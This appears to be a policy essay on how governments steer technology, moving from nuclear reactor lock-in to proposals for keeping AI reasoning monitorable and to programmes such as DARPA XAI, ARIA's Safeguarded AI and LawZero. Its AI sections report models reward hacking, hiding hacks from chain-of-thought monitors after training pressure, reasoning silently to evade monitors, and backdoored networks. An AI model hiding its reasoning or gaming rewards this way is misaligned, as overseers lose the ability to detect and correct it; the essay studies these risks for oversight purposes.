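The US government gave an early advantage in nuclear power to the light-water reactor, a design that suited the Navy's submarines because it can be very compact. It uses ordinary water both to slow down neutrons, which keeps the reaction going, and to carry away heat. Its weakness is that the fuel continues to produce heat after the reaction stops and can melt if the cooling water is lost, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

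Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. The economist Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 study, *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, that light-water reactors won instead because the Navy had already paid for much of their development when the government decided it wanted a civilian power station quickly.

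Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team built that station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. According to *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* in Physics Today, the team adapted a design for the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise and had the plant running less than four years after breaking ground. Milton Shaw, who led the work, took charge of the government's civilian reactor development in 1964.

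Subsidies then extended light water's lead. The United States offered European buyers loans and enriched uranium on good terms. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but gained experience that made later plants easier to sell. This is the process in Arthur's model, with governments and manufacturers subsidizing the early adopters. Even France, which had wanted Euratom to choose natural-uranium reactors, switched to light water in 1969.

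Nuclear power settled on light water reactors, in large part because governments supported them. Whether the field lost a safer design as a result is disputed. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), an essay on the social science blog Understanding Society, argues that light water reactors blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* claims that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

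The alternatives had attractive safety features. In some gas-cooled designs, a large mass of graphite absorbs heat, so the fuel warms up slowly if cooling fails. In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel is liquid, so operators can drain it into tanks where the reaction stops. The US government ran a small experimental molten-salt reactor in the 1960s but ended the programme in the 1970s.

But the alternatives that utilities built also had problems. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors suffered long delays and large cost overruns, and Britain chose light water for the last plant it completed in the twentieth century. A helium-cooled plant in Colorado was so unreliable that its owner closed it in 1989. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used water for cooling but graphite to slow the neutrons, a combination that made it dangerously unstable at low power.

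Supporters of the alternatives can reasonably reply that these reactors never had the same investment or experience, but the same argument could defend almost any abandoned design. Serious accidents are also too rare for a reliable comparison between one widely used type of reactor and a few examples of another. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) assessed advanced reactors that vendors had been invited to present, using criteria that included safety and cost. Such a review can reveal weaknesses in a design but not how the reactor would perform over decades of use.

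Cowan's history is therefore stronger evidence that governments can lock a field into a design than that they chose the wrong one here. Liebowitz and Margolis would also ask whether anyone could have known better at the time. In the 1950s officials had little evidence about the safety of any large reactor, which was a good reason to keep developing several types for longer.

### Four conditions for success

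These cases suggest that a government can more easily move a field onto a safer design under four conditions: officials can measure the property they want, the safer design costs only a little more, the rule covers everyone who sells the product, and a working alternative exists. The table below applies these conditions to each case. No government was trying to make the nuclear industry switch to a safer reactor, so that row describes what a government would have faced if it had tried.

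| Case | Measurable property | Modest extra cost | Rule covers all sellers | Working alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, higher grades | Partly, with long disputes | No | No | Few, and late |
| Ada | Use of the language, but not safety | No, at first | No, only military projects | Yes, with poor early tools |
| Memory-safe languages | Yes, by counting flaws | Yes for new code | No | Yes |
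| Car exhaust | Yes, in grams per mile | Modest enough for carmakers to stay in business | Yes | Prototypes by 1973 |
| Light-water reactors | Only in part, because accidents are rare | Unknown | No | Disputed |

Car exhaust comes closest to meeting all four. Being able to measure emissions was especially useful because it let Ruckelshaus set intermediate limits and let Honda compete with a different engine. But even with a good measurement, regulators have to guard against cheating. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them.

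Memory-safe languages are spreading even though no general rule requires them, because the companies that adopt them get much of the benefit. A rule matters more when the benefit goes to other people, as it does with clean air. The US military could require secure systems and Ada for its own projects, but companies that found the requirements too expensive could concentrate on their other customers.

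The alternative design doesn't have to be finished when the government acts. Carmakers had only prototype catalysts in 1973, and NSA officials had only early security kernels when they published the Orange Book. But a carmaker could add a catalyst to an existing engine, while a company aiming for the book's A1 rating had to design much of its system from scratch. Rust has a similar advantage over Ada because programmers can introduce it gradually.

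The conditions come from these few cases, so the table cannot test them. Europe's failure with HD-MAC television gives some outside support, since the rule did not cover the satellite that Sky used. China's 3G policy shows the risk of a rule with no gaps, because customers waited years for a service that already worked elsewhere.

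## What do proposals to steer AI architectures ask for?

Most proposals to steer AI architectures ask for one of four things: reasoning that people can read, AI that has no goals, proofs that a system will stay within set limits, or models whose inner workings are simple enough for people to understand. The leading models already do much of their reasoning in readable text, so the first proposal mainly asks developers to keep this. The other three ask for designs that researchers have so far built only in small or specialised versions.

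### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

All four apply differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently block a technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence which technologies came first.

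If a dangerous technology arrives in ten years and a defence against it in fourteen, people will be unprotected for four years. Research that brings only the defence forward by three years would cut that period to one year, but research that brings both forward by three years wouldn't shorten it.

*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky product less harmful, as the catalytic converter did for cars. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from an existing danger. Substitutes, such as electric cars in place of petrol cars, do the same job with less risk. Most proposals about AI architecture are for a substitute, meaning another way to build a capable system.

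It can be hard to tell in advance which technologies are protective. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, showed how to train an AI system using people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made language models easier to direct, but it also helped turn them into popular chatbots, which drew far more money into AI.

### Why models reason in words

Nearly all leading AI models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer passes long lists of numbers to the layer above. At the top, the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and starts again from the bottom. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes.

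A model therefore has to write down intermediate results when a problem takes more steps than one pass through its layers allows. Asked to multiply 47 by 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and that 47 × 6 is 282, then read both numbers and add them to get 1,692. This written working is called its chain of thought. Current models can do a multiplication this small without it, but not a long proof or a complicated plan.

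*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives developers an unusual chance to catch bad behaviour. A second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious before the model acts. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. The paper's 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

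Some tasks require a model to think in writing, while on others it only tends to. A monitor that reads this writing is more reliable on the first kind of task, because a model that hides its reasoning will probably fail. Even then, the model could write harmless-looking text and do the incriminating part of its reasoning silently, if that part is short enough.

Some newer designs can reason with less written text. A latent reasoning model feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of turning it into a token. An internal state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Recurrent networks, an older design, carry a running summary from one token to the next.

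Developers have commercial reasons to use these designs. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that looping can make a model much cheaper to run and that OpenAI had used it in part of its Astra model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and he and other OpenAI researchers said it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak.

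Several of the critics Kahn quotes worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. This is how lock-in happens in Arthur's model, since each company that works on looped models improves them and makes them more attractive to the next.

### Counting the steps that nobody can read

The argument over Astra is partly about how much looping is too much, which requires a measure. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. It counts only steps that must happen one after another, because calculations done in parallel don't lengthen the chain.

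Their simplest example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four artificial neurons each, and one output. Each basic operation takes at most two numbers, and the steps add up as follows:

1. In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function that turns negative results into zero. That takes 2 steps.
2. In the second layer, each neuron multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds them up in pairs (2 steps), and applies the function again (1 step). That takes 4 steps.
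3. The output multiplies four results by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9 steps. Suppose the network runs 100 times and feeds each output back in as the next input. The longest unreadable chain is still 9 steps if every output is a readable word, but it is 900 steps if the outputs are numbers that nobody can interpret.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same arithmetic to calculate upper limits for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. The last row of the table below is a hypothetical version of the smallest Gemma model that takes 1,000 steps of latent reasoning. The calculation for that row multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps, following a rule from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

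| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper limit) |
|---|---|
| Tiny network, 100 runs with readable outputs | 9 |
| Tiny network, 100 runs with unreadable outputs | 900 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 11,662 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, with 1,000 latent steps | about 4.5 million |

Making an ordinary transformer bigger adds little depth. The largest Gemma model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only about 2.6 times as deep, and doubling the length of text it handles adds only 20 steps to its depth. Redwood Research, which counts depth slightly differently, found that no open-source model with a written chain of thought had a depth above 17,000. Looping, which runs the same layers repeatedly, falls in between. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, but a developer could also run them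 50 times, for about the depth of 3,000 layers.

The result depends on which points count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a point if the model first learned to produce human-readable material there, such as text or code, and if nobody has since added other kinds of output or redesigned the model to treat those outputs as something else. Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can apply this test before training starts, so officials could assess a model before the developer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

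But the measure shows how much a model could do silently, which is only weak evidence of how much it does. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That difference is small compared with the jump to latent reasoning, though Redwood Research considers a doubling equal to years of ordinary growth. Redwood also notes that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth may be part of the reason, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, which includes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute.

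The count can also be misleading. Redwood Research thinks DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, scores too high because it performs a long series of very small calculations. A group of models that already had great depth could switch from exchanging text to exchanging internal numbers without changing the count.

### The monitorability tax

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to accept higher costs or worse performance, a trade-off called the monitorability tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured one version of it. In some of the company's 13 evaluations, researchers changed part of a task and tested whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour had changed. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and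 answers.

OpenAI then compared models of different sizes. It found that a small model that reasons at length can nearly match a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor because more of its work appears in the text, but it needs more computing. The company trained each size only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The comparison was also between ordinary transformers, so the extra computing and lost performance from giving up latent reasoning could be much larger or smaller.

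The size of the tax matters because much of the benefit of readable reasoning goes to people other than the developer. Suppose readable reasoning prevents accidents that would cost society $1 billion a year, of which the developer would bear $150 million. The developer has reason to keep the reasoning readable if the tax is $100 million, but at $300 million it would save money by giving up readability, even though keeping it would leave society $700 million better off.

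*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes keeping AI reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them keep readable designs, but each fears losing customers to a rival that doesn't. The report considers voluntary agreements between companies, national policies and international agreements, and argues that the choice depends on how much developers give up by keeping readable designs. In every case, it recommends that governments prepare ways to verify what developers are doing, and that researchers look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case companies adopt them anyway.

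The leading developers have accepted a weak version of the norm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods give as much insight. The recommendation applies only "all else equal", so it does not cover cases where a latent design is much cheaper.

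### Asking for disclosure first

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how quickly they are moving towards latent reasoning, so several proposals call for disclosure before any limits. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training.

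*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps those monitors. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, however, so publishing all four is feasible.

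Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further and covers models that companies have not released. It asks for three things:

- Companies would regularly report the range of opaque serial depth across their most capable models, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. They would ideally also disclose whether their AI agents communicate in internal numbers instead of text.
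- Companies would share their evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would check it and run experiments of their own.
- Companies would publish a policy that explains which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design was safe to monitor, and how they will trade performance against monitorability.

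The reports would cover any internal general-purpose model, including prototypes, at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research argues that a design is easier for a company to abandon early in its development. Cohen and Noll found the same in American government programmes, where political support for a project grew once construction began.

Companies will object that their architectures are trade secrets. The proposal includes ways to limit what they would have to reveal. Evaluators could interview employees instead of inspecting the design, and employees could alert them to false statements. A company could also give its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's. Redwood Research accepts that companies would still have to share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it.

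Disclosure would give other companies and governments earlier warning and provide the measurements that any later rule would need, but it would not stop a company willing to publish a bad number.

### When readable reasoning stops being informative

Keeping the architecture may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task properly.

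Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent during training. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Yet the model would have seemed to be improving to someone reading its chain of thought.

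In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any released model, and the effect may differ in larger runs. Still, opaque serial depth would have been the same before and after the run.

Training may also weaken monitoring in ways that are harder to avoid. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Some architectural changes also improved this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both make models better at controlling what appears in their chain of thought. The researchers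 expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

If they are right, a government that preserved today's architecture would gain some time, but not a permanent benefit. Korbak and colleagues also warn against an unconditional commitment, because a rule that protected the chain of thought from all direct training could block training that might one day make models safer.

### AI without goals

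Most developers are building agents, AI systems that take actions to pursue objectives. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a member of CIFAR's neural network programme, and his colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would try to explain and predict the world without trying to change it. A system with no goals would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off.

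The design has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other answers questions by weighing the predictions of all the theories. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant. One theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, puts the chance of serious harm at 1 per cent. A rival theory, with a probability of 10 per cent, puts it at 60 per cent. The weighted answer is

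0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%

If the plant's limit is 5 per cent, the system blocks the change, whereas a system that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the design, with about $30 million from donors. Much of the early evidence is theoretical. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) sets out conditions under which a system could calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm even if it did not know which theory was true. The paper tests the idea in a simple simulated game in which a bad choice could cause an explosion. The real world allows too many theories to list, so a practical system would need a neural network to estimate the weighted answer. Its estimates might be least accurate in unusual situations, where people would need them most.

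The main objection to Scientist AI is that customers want AI that does things. Another is that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to check the actions of ordinary agents, which would let companies keep selling them. But the checker would have to understand an agent's plans about as well as the agent did, so it would need to be nearly as capable.

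### AI with proofs

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described a different approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design combines a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what the system must not do, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the world model is correct. The proof may establish certainty or only a limit on the probability of harm. The design is meant to make AI controllable even if nobody can interpret the neural network that proposes the actions.

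Take a self-driving delivery van that can see 40 metres ahead. The world model assumes that its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The specification requires it to stop before it hits a stationary object. At speed v, with braking rate a, the van needs a distance of

v² / 2a

Ignoring reaction time, a van travelling at 20 metres per second needs exactly 40 metres to stop, so the verifier can prove that any lower speed is safe. On an icy road, however, the brakes might slow the van by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 100 metres to stop from the same speed. The van would crash because the world model was wrong, even though the proof contains no mistake.

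The designers could assume that the roads are always icy. The van would then be safe in more conditions, but it would have to stay below about 13 metres per second even on a dry summer day. A cautious world model therefore reduces performance, much as the monitorability tax does.

Engineers have proved important properties of real software. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The proof covered the code itself, unlike an A1 proof under the Orange Book. The team needed about 20 person-years to verify 8,700 lines. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of experimental neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, for avoiding aircraft collisions. The largest language models are many millions of times bigger than these networks.

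AI can now write long proofs that computers check, so labour is becoming less of an obstacle. It is harder to describe the world as exactly as a mathematician can state a theorem. Nobody has a reliable equation, for example, for how a chatbot's advice will affect a depressed teenager. Supporters, who have received some public money from Britain, answer that the approach can start in areas that already have good models, such as electricity grids. That would leave out the general-purpose assistants that worry many of the people who want to steer AI.

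### Models built to be interpretable

Most interpretability researchers study networks after training, when a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Others want to change the architecture before training so that the parts are easier to understand. They have tried at least three kinds of design, with very different drawbacks.

A sparse model has far fewer connections than an ordinary network, in which each neuron influences nearly every neuron in the next layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced almost all of the connections to zero during training. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do a particular job, such as deciding whether a piece of Python code should end in a single or a double quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary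 models of similar ability, and the researchers could follow some of them step by step.

Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of comparable ability, partly because current chips are designed for dense networks. If that ratio held at larger scales, a sparse equivalent of a model that now costs $100 million to train would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues suggest using small sparse models to study particular behaviours of larger models, which would make the method a research tool rather than a replacement for ordinary architectures.

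Modular models divide work among parts with more distinct jobs. Many leading models already contain "experts", sub-networks that each handle only some tokens, but developers design them for efficiency, and it is often unclear what each one does. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Xingyi Yang and colleagues changed how a model chooses its experts. Their model was easier to interpret and predicted text slightly better than GPT-2, so interpretability did not seem to worsen performance at that scale. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards.

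A larger test came in February 2026, when the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that makes most of its predictions through concepts users can inspect and adjust. The company says the model reaches about 90 per cent of the capability of existing models with less training data. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan might accept the lower capability, but a company competing to build the best coding agent would be much less likely to. Researchers have also found that the concepts in earlier models of this type can carry information their labels do not describe, so the labels do not guarantee that people understand what the model is doing.

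Hybrid symbolic designs combine a neural network with explicit rules like those of the Fifth Generation project. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry uses a language model to suggest additions to a diagram, such as a new line, and a symbolic program to work out what follows. On a set of 30 olympiad geometry problems, the symbolic program solved 14 by itself and the two together solved 25. Its successor, which the company described in 2025, solved 42 of 50 problems in a newer set. People can check every step of the proofs, but they can't see why the network suggested a particular line.

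Geometry suits this design because its rules are exact and complete. Even there, general-purpose systems may overtake it, much as workstations overtook MITI's logic machines. In 2024 Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 and another system based on formal proofs to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a general-purpose Gemini model solved five of that year's six in ordinary language.

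## What have governments' own attempts to steer AI achieved?

Governments have begun paying for AI that people can explain or control, but none of their programmes has yet changed the architecture of the leading models. DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, produced useful tools and experiments while the rest of the field moved to larger and more opaque networks. Britain planned to fund a specialised AI system with mathematical guarantees, but dropped the plan because general models were improving so fast. Canada and Germany made larger commitments in 2026, which are too recent to have produced results.

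Some of these programmes are meant to find a safer kind of AI, and others to find any new path on which their country could lead.

| Programme | Main aim | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (US, 2017–2021) | AI that military users can understand | Tens of millions of dollars |
| AI Action Plan research (US, promised 2025) | Understandable and controllable AI, especially for defence | No sum in the plan |
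| Safeguarded AI (UK, 2024–2027) | Safety | £59 million |
| LawZero (Canada and Germany, 2026) | Safety, plus national computing capacity | Up to C$300 million |
| Next Frontier AI Challenge (Germany, 2026–2028) | European AI companies on a new path | €125 million |
| Alternative routes to general AI (China) | National advantage | Spread over many budgets |

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA began planning the programme in 2015, when neural networks were overtaking older methods. Unlike an expert system, a neural network could not list the rules behind its answer. DARPA intended the programme for people such as intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to act on a computer's recommendation.

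The agency chose 11 teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. Oregon State University's team received $6.5 million over four years. The teams could follow any of three strategies:

- They could build models with a structure that people can follow from the start.
- They could alter neural networks so that they learned recognisable features or produced explanations along with their answers.
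- They could leave a network alone and experiment on it from outside. For example, researchers might vary the income on a loan application until a refusal became an approval, and so work out a simple rule that approximates the network's behaviour. The rule may fail in cases they did not try.

DARPA originally planned to test every team on one of two shared problems. It then let them work on many different problems and had the Naval Research Laboratory score how well each team designed its user experiments. This made sense, because a radiologist and a driver need different explanations, but it left the programme without a common measure like the word error rate, which speech researchers had used to tell which method worked best.

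*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, the programme's second manager, describes several of the results, including a technique called Guided Zoom. It finds the parts of a photograph that led a network to its answer and compares them with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the two don't match, the technique can correct the answer. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. DARPA had expected explanation to reduce accuracy, so even these small gains were encouraging. However, they came from adding a check to an ordinary network, so they are little evidence of how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by building a network that is interpretable throughout.

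Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a program that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. It explained each decision by showing earlier X-rays, selected to teach the user how it classifies images. Radiologists who saw these examples could predict the program's output better than they could identify collapsed lungs. Carnegie Mellon's team built a tool for detecting networks sabotaged during training, for instance to give a wrong answer when a picture contains a coloured patch. In 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors then available.

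About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred AI that explained its decisions, but the explanations improved their own performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Explanations that took too much effort to interpret could make people perform worse. In one study, people trusted a self-driving car considerably more if they could give it advice as well as receive explanations.

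Trust and preference are weak measures of understanding, since a plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. About 85 per cent of the participants also worked unsupervised, many of them on a website that pays people for small tasks, so they may not have behaved like trained analysts. Oregon State's researchers used a more demanding measure, which was how well people found flaws in an AI's reasoning. They gave some participants a structured procedure for reviewing the AI's decisions, adapted from the reviews soldiers hold after an operation. Those participants found more of the flaws, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

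The programme ended in 2021 with a public collection of software and papers. It helped prompt much more research on explanation, but researchers had published influential methods before it started, and European data protection law gave companies another reason to be interested.

Within two years of the end of DARPA's programme, mainstream developers were concentrating on large language models, whose architecture the programme had done little to shape. Most of its teams had been explaining the kinds of network that companies already used, so their work gave companies little reason to build a different kind. Models now do reason in readable text, but mainly because researchers found that writing out the steps improves the answers.

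### The promises in America's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to use AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail). DARPA would lead the programme, with help from the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. The plan also called for the next national strategy for AI research to prioritise these subjects, and for events where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

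The plan's main goal was for the United States to win a global race in AI, and better understanding of models was one way to use them more widely. The plan set no budget, deadline or measure of success for research into understanding models.

That makes it easy to claim the promise has been kept without any new spending. DARPA was already paying for related work that an official could describe as fulfilling the plan, including AI Quantified, a programme announced in 2024 to look for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. A fair assessment would count only grants that the agencies would not otherwise have made. Even new grants would favour interpretable AI only indirectly, because companies would remain free to ignore the results.

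### Why Britain stopped funding a specialised model

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows DARPA in relying on programme directors who can start and stop projects. In 2024 one of them, David Dalrymple, launched Safeguarded AI to develop AI with proofs, as he and his colleagues had proposed. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for describing the world precisely and checking proofs, and one non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning needed to use them. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

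The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another system act only within proven limits. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the original aim was to show that gatekeepers were economically useful and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through them. Few government programmes have tried so directly to change how the whole field builds and uses AI.

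ARIA's list of funding calls, *Safeguarded AI*, shows that the agency offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. As the closing date approached, Dalrymple came to think he would probably choose none of them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop. When he mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

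The programme changed again in 2026, when ARIA cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now describes as false. The gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get equally powerful AI without one. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

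### From a new kind of AI to better tools

The remaining programme, due to end in late 2027, aims to greatly reduce the labour needed for proofs. At the rate engineers verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. ARIA wants large groups of AI agents to do most of this work.

One way to do it safely is to separate finding a proof from checking it. Suppose a neural network controls the heating of a chemical tank, and engineers want to know that the temperature will settle at its target. They could look for a certificate, a mathematical quantity that guarantees this result if it behaves in a certain way. Here the certificate might be the gap between the actual temperature and the target. If a checker can prove that the network always at least halves the gap each minute, a gap of 8 degrees must shrink to 1 degree or less within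 three minutes. Real systems need far more complicated certificates, and AI may have to search for a long time to find one. But the search doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small, well-tested program checks the result.

The engineers must still describe the tank correctly and set the right requirements. As AI writes more of the proofs, Ammann expects most of the remaining risk to lie in those descriptions and requirements, so part of the money goes to helping people review them.

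ARIA's current call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. The approach has a good precedent in HACMS, a DARPA programme in which software that included seL4 withstood prolonged attacks, even on a helicopter that carries people. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, now runs ARIA.

In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, ARIA's programme has moved from developing a substitute for ordinary AI towards developing a defensive technology. Better-protected water systems and power grids would be useful whichever kind of AI dominates, but the programme is now much less of an attempt to influence which kind does.

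### What ARIA's flexibility achieved

ARIA changed course about a year and a half after the programme began, before it had awarded the £18 million, whereas MITI kept building its logic machine for a decade. ARIA's decision was easier because the money had not yet created jobs or contracts for anyone to defend, as Cohen and Noll's American cases would suggest. It also helped that the director could admit a change of mind to colleagues with the power to act on it.

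Flexibility also had drawbacks. Teams had spent months on proposals for a grant that was cancelled, and researchers may be more cautious about applying next time. Nobody will learn whether the specialised system would have worked, and nobody outside ARIA has shown that the new plan is better. Dalrymple's forecast was about what general models would be able to do, not whether people would be able to rely on them. Ammann accepts that the value of the tools depends partly on how reliable and well aligned those models turn out to be.

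The decision was probably right, because £18 million is far less than the largest AI companies spend. A specialised model has to beat the general models on sale by the time it is finished, just as MITI's machines had to beat the workstations of 1992. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it becomes more useful as general models get better at writing proofs.

Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use ARIA's free tools to train their models, because a checker that requires a proof for every case is harder to fool than a set of tests. This could reduce reward hacking in programming and mathematics, but it would also make the models more capable. A government that funds tools for use with the main path may therefore speed up that path.

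### Public money for LawZero

Canada has made a larger bet on a single alternative, Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop. LawZero began with private donors, and The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that it had raised more than US$35 million in total. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a letter of intent for the government to become a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero was then planning to grow to more than 200 staff and could not yet say how much money it wanted from the government.

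Five days before the minister spoke, Canada and Germany agreed to work together more closely on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes an agreement between "trusted partners" on advanced technologies. On 16 September the two countries promised LawZero joint funding of up to C$300 million, several times what donors had provided (LawZero, 2026).

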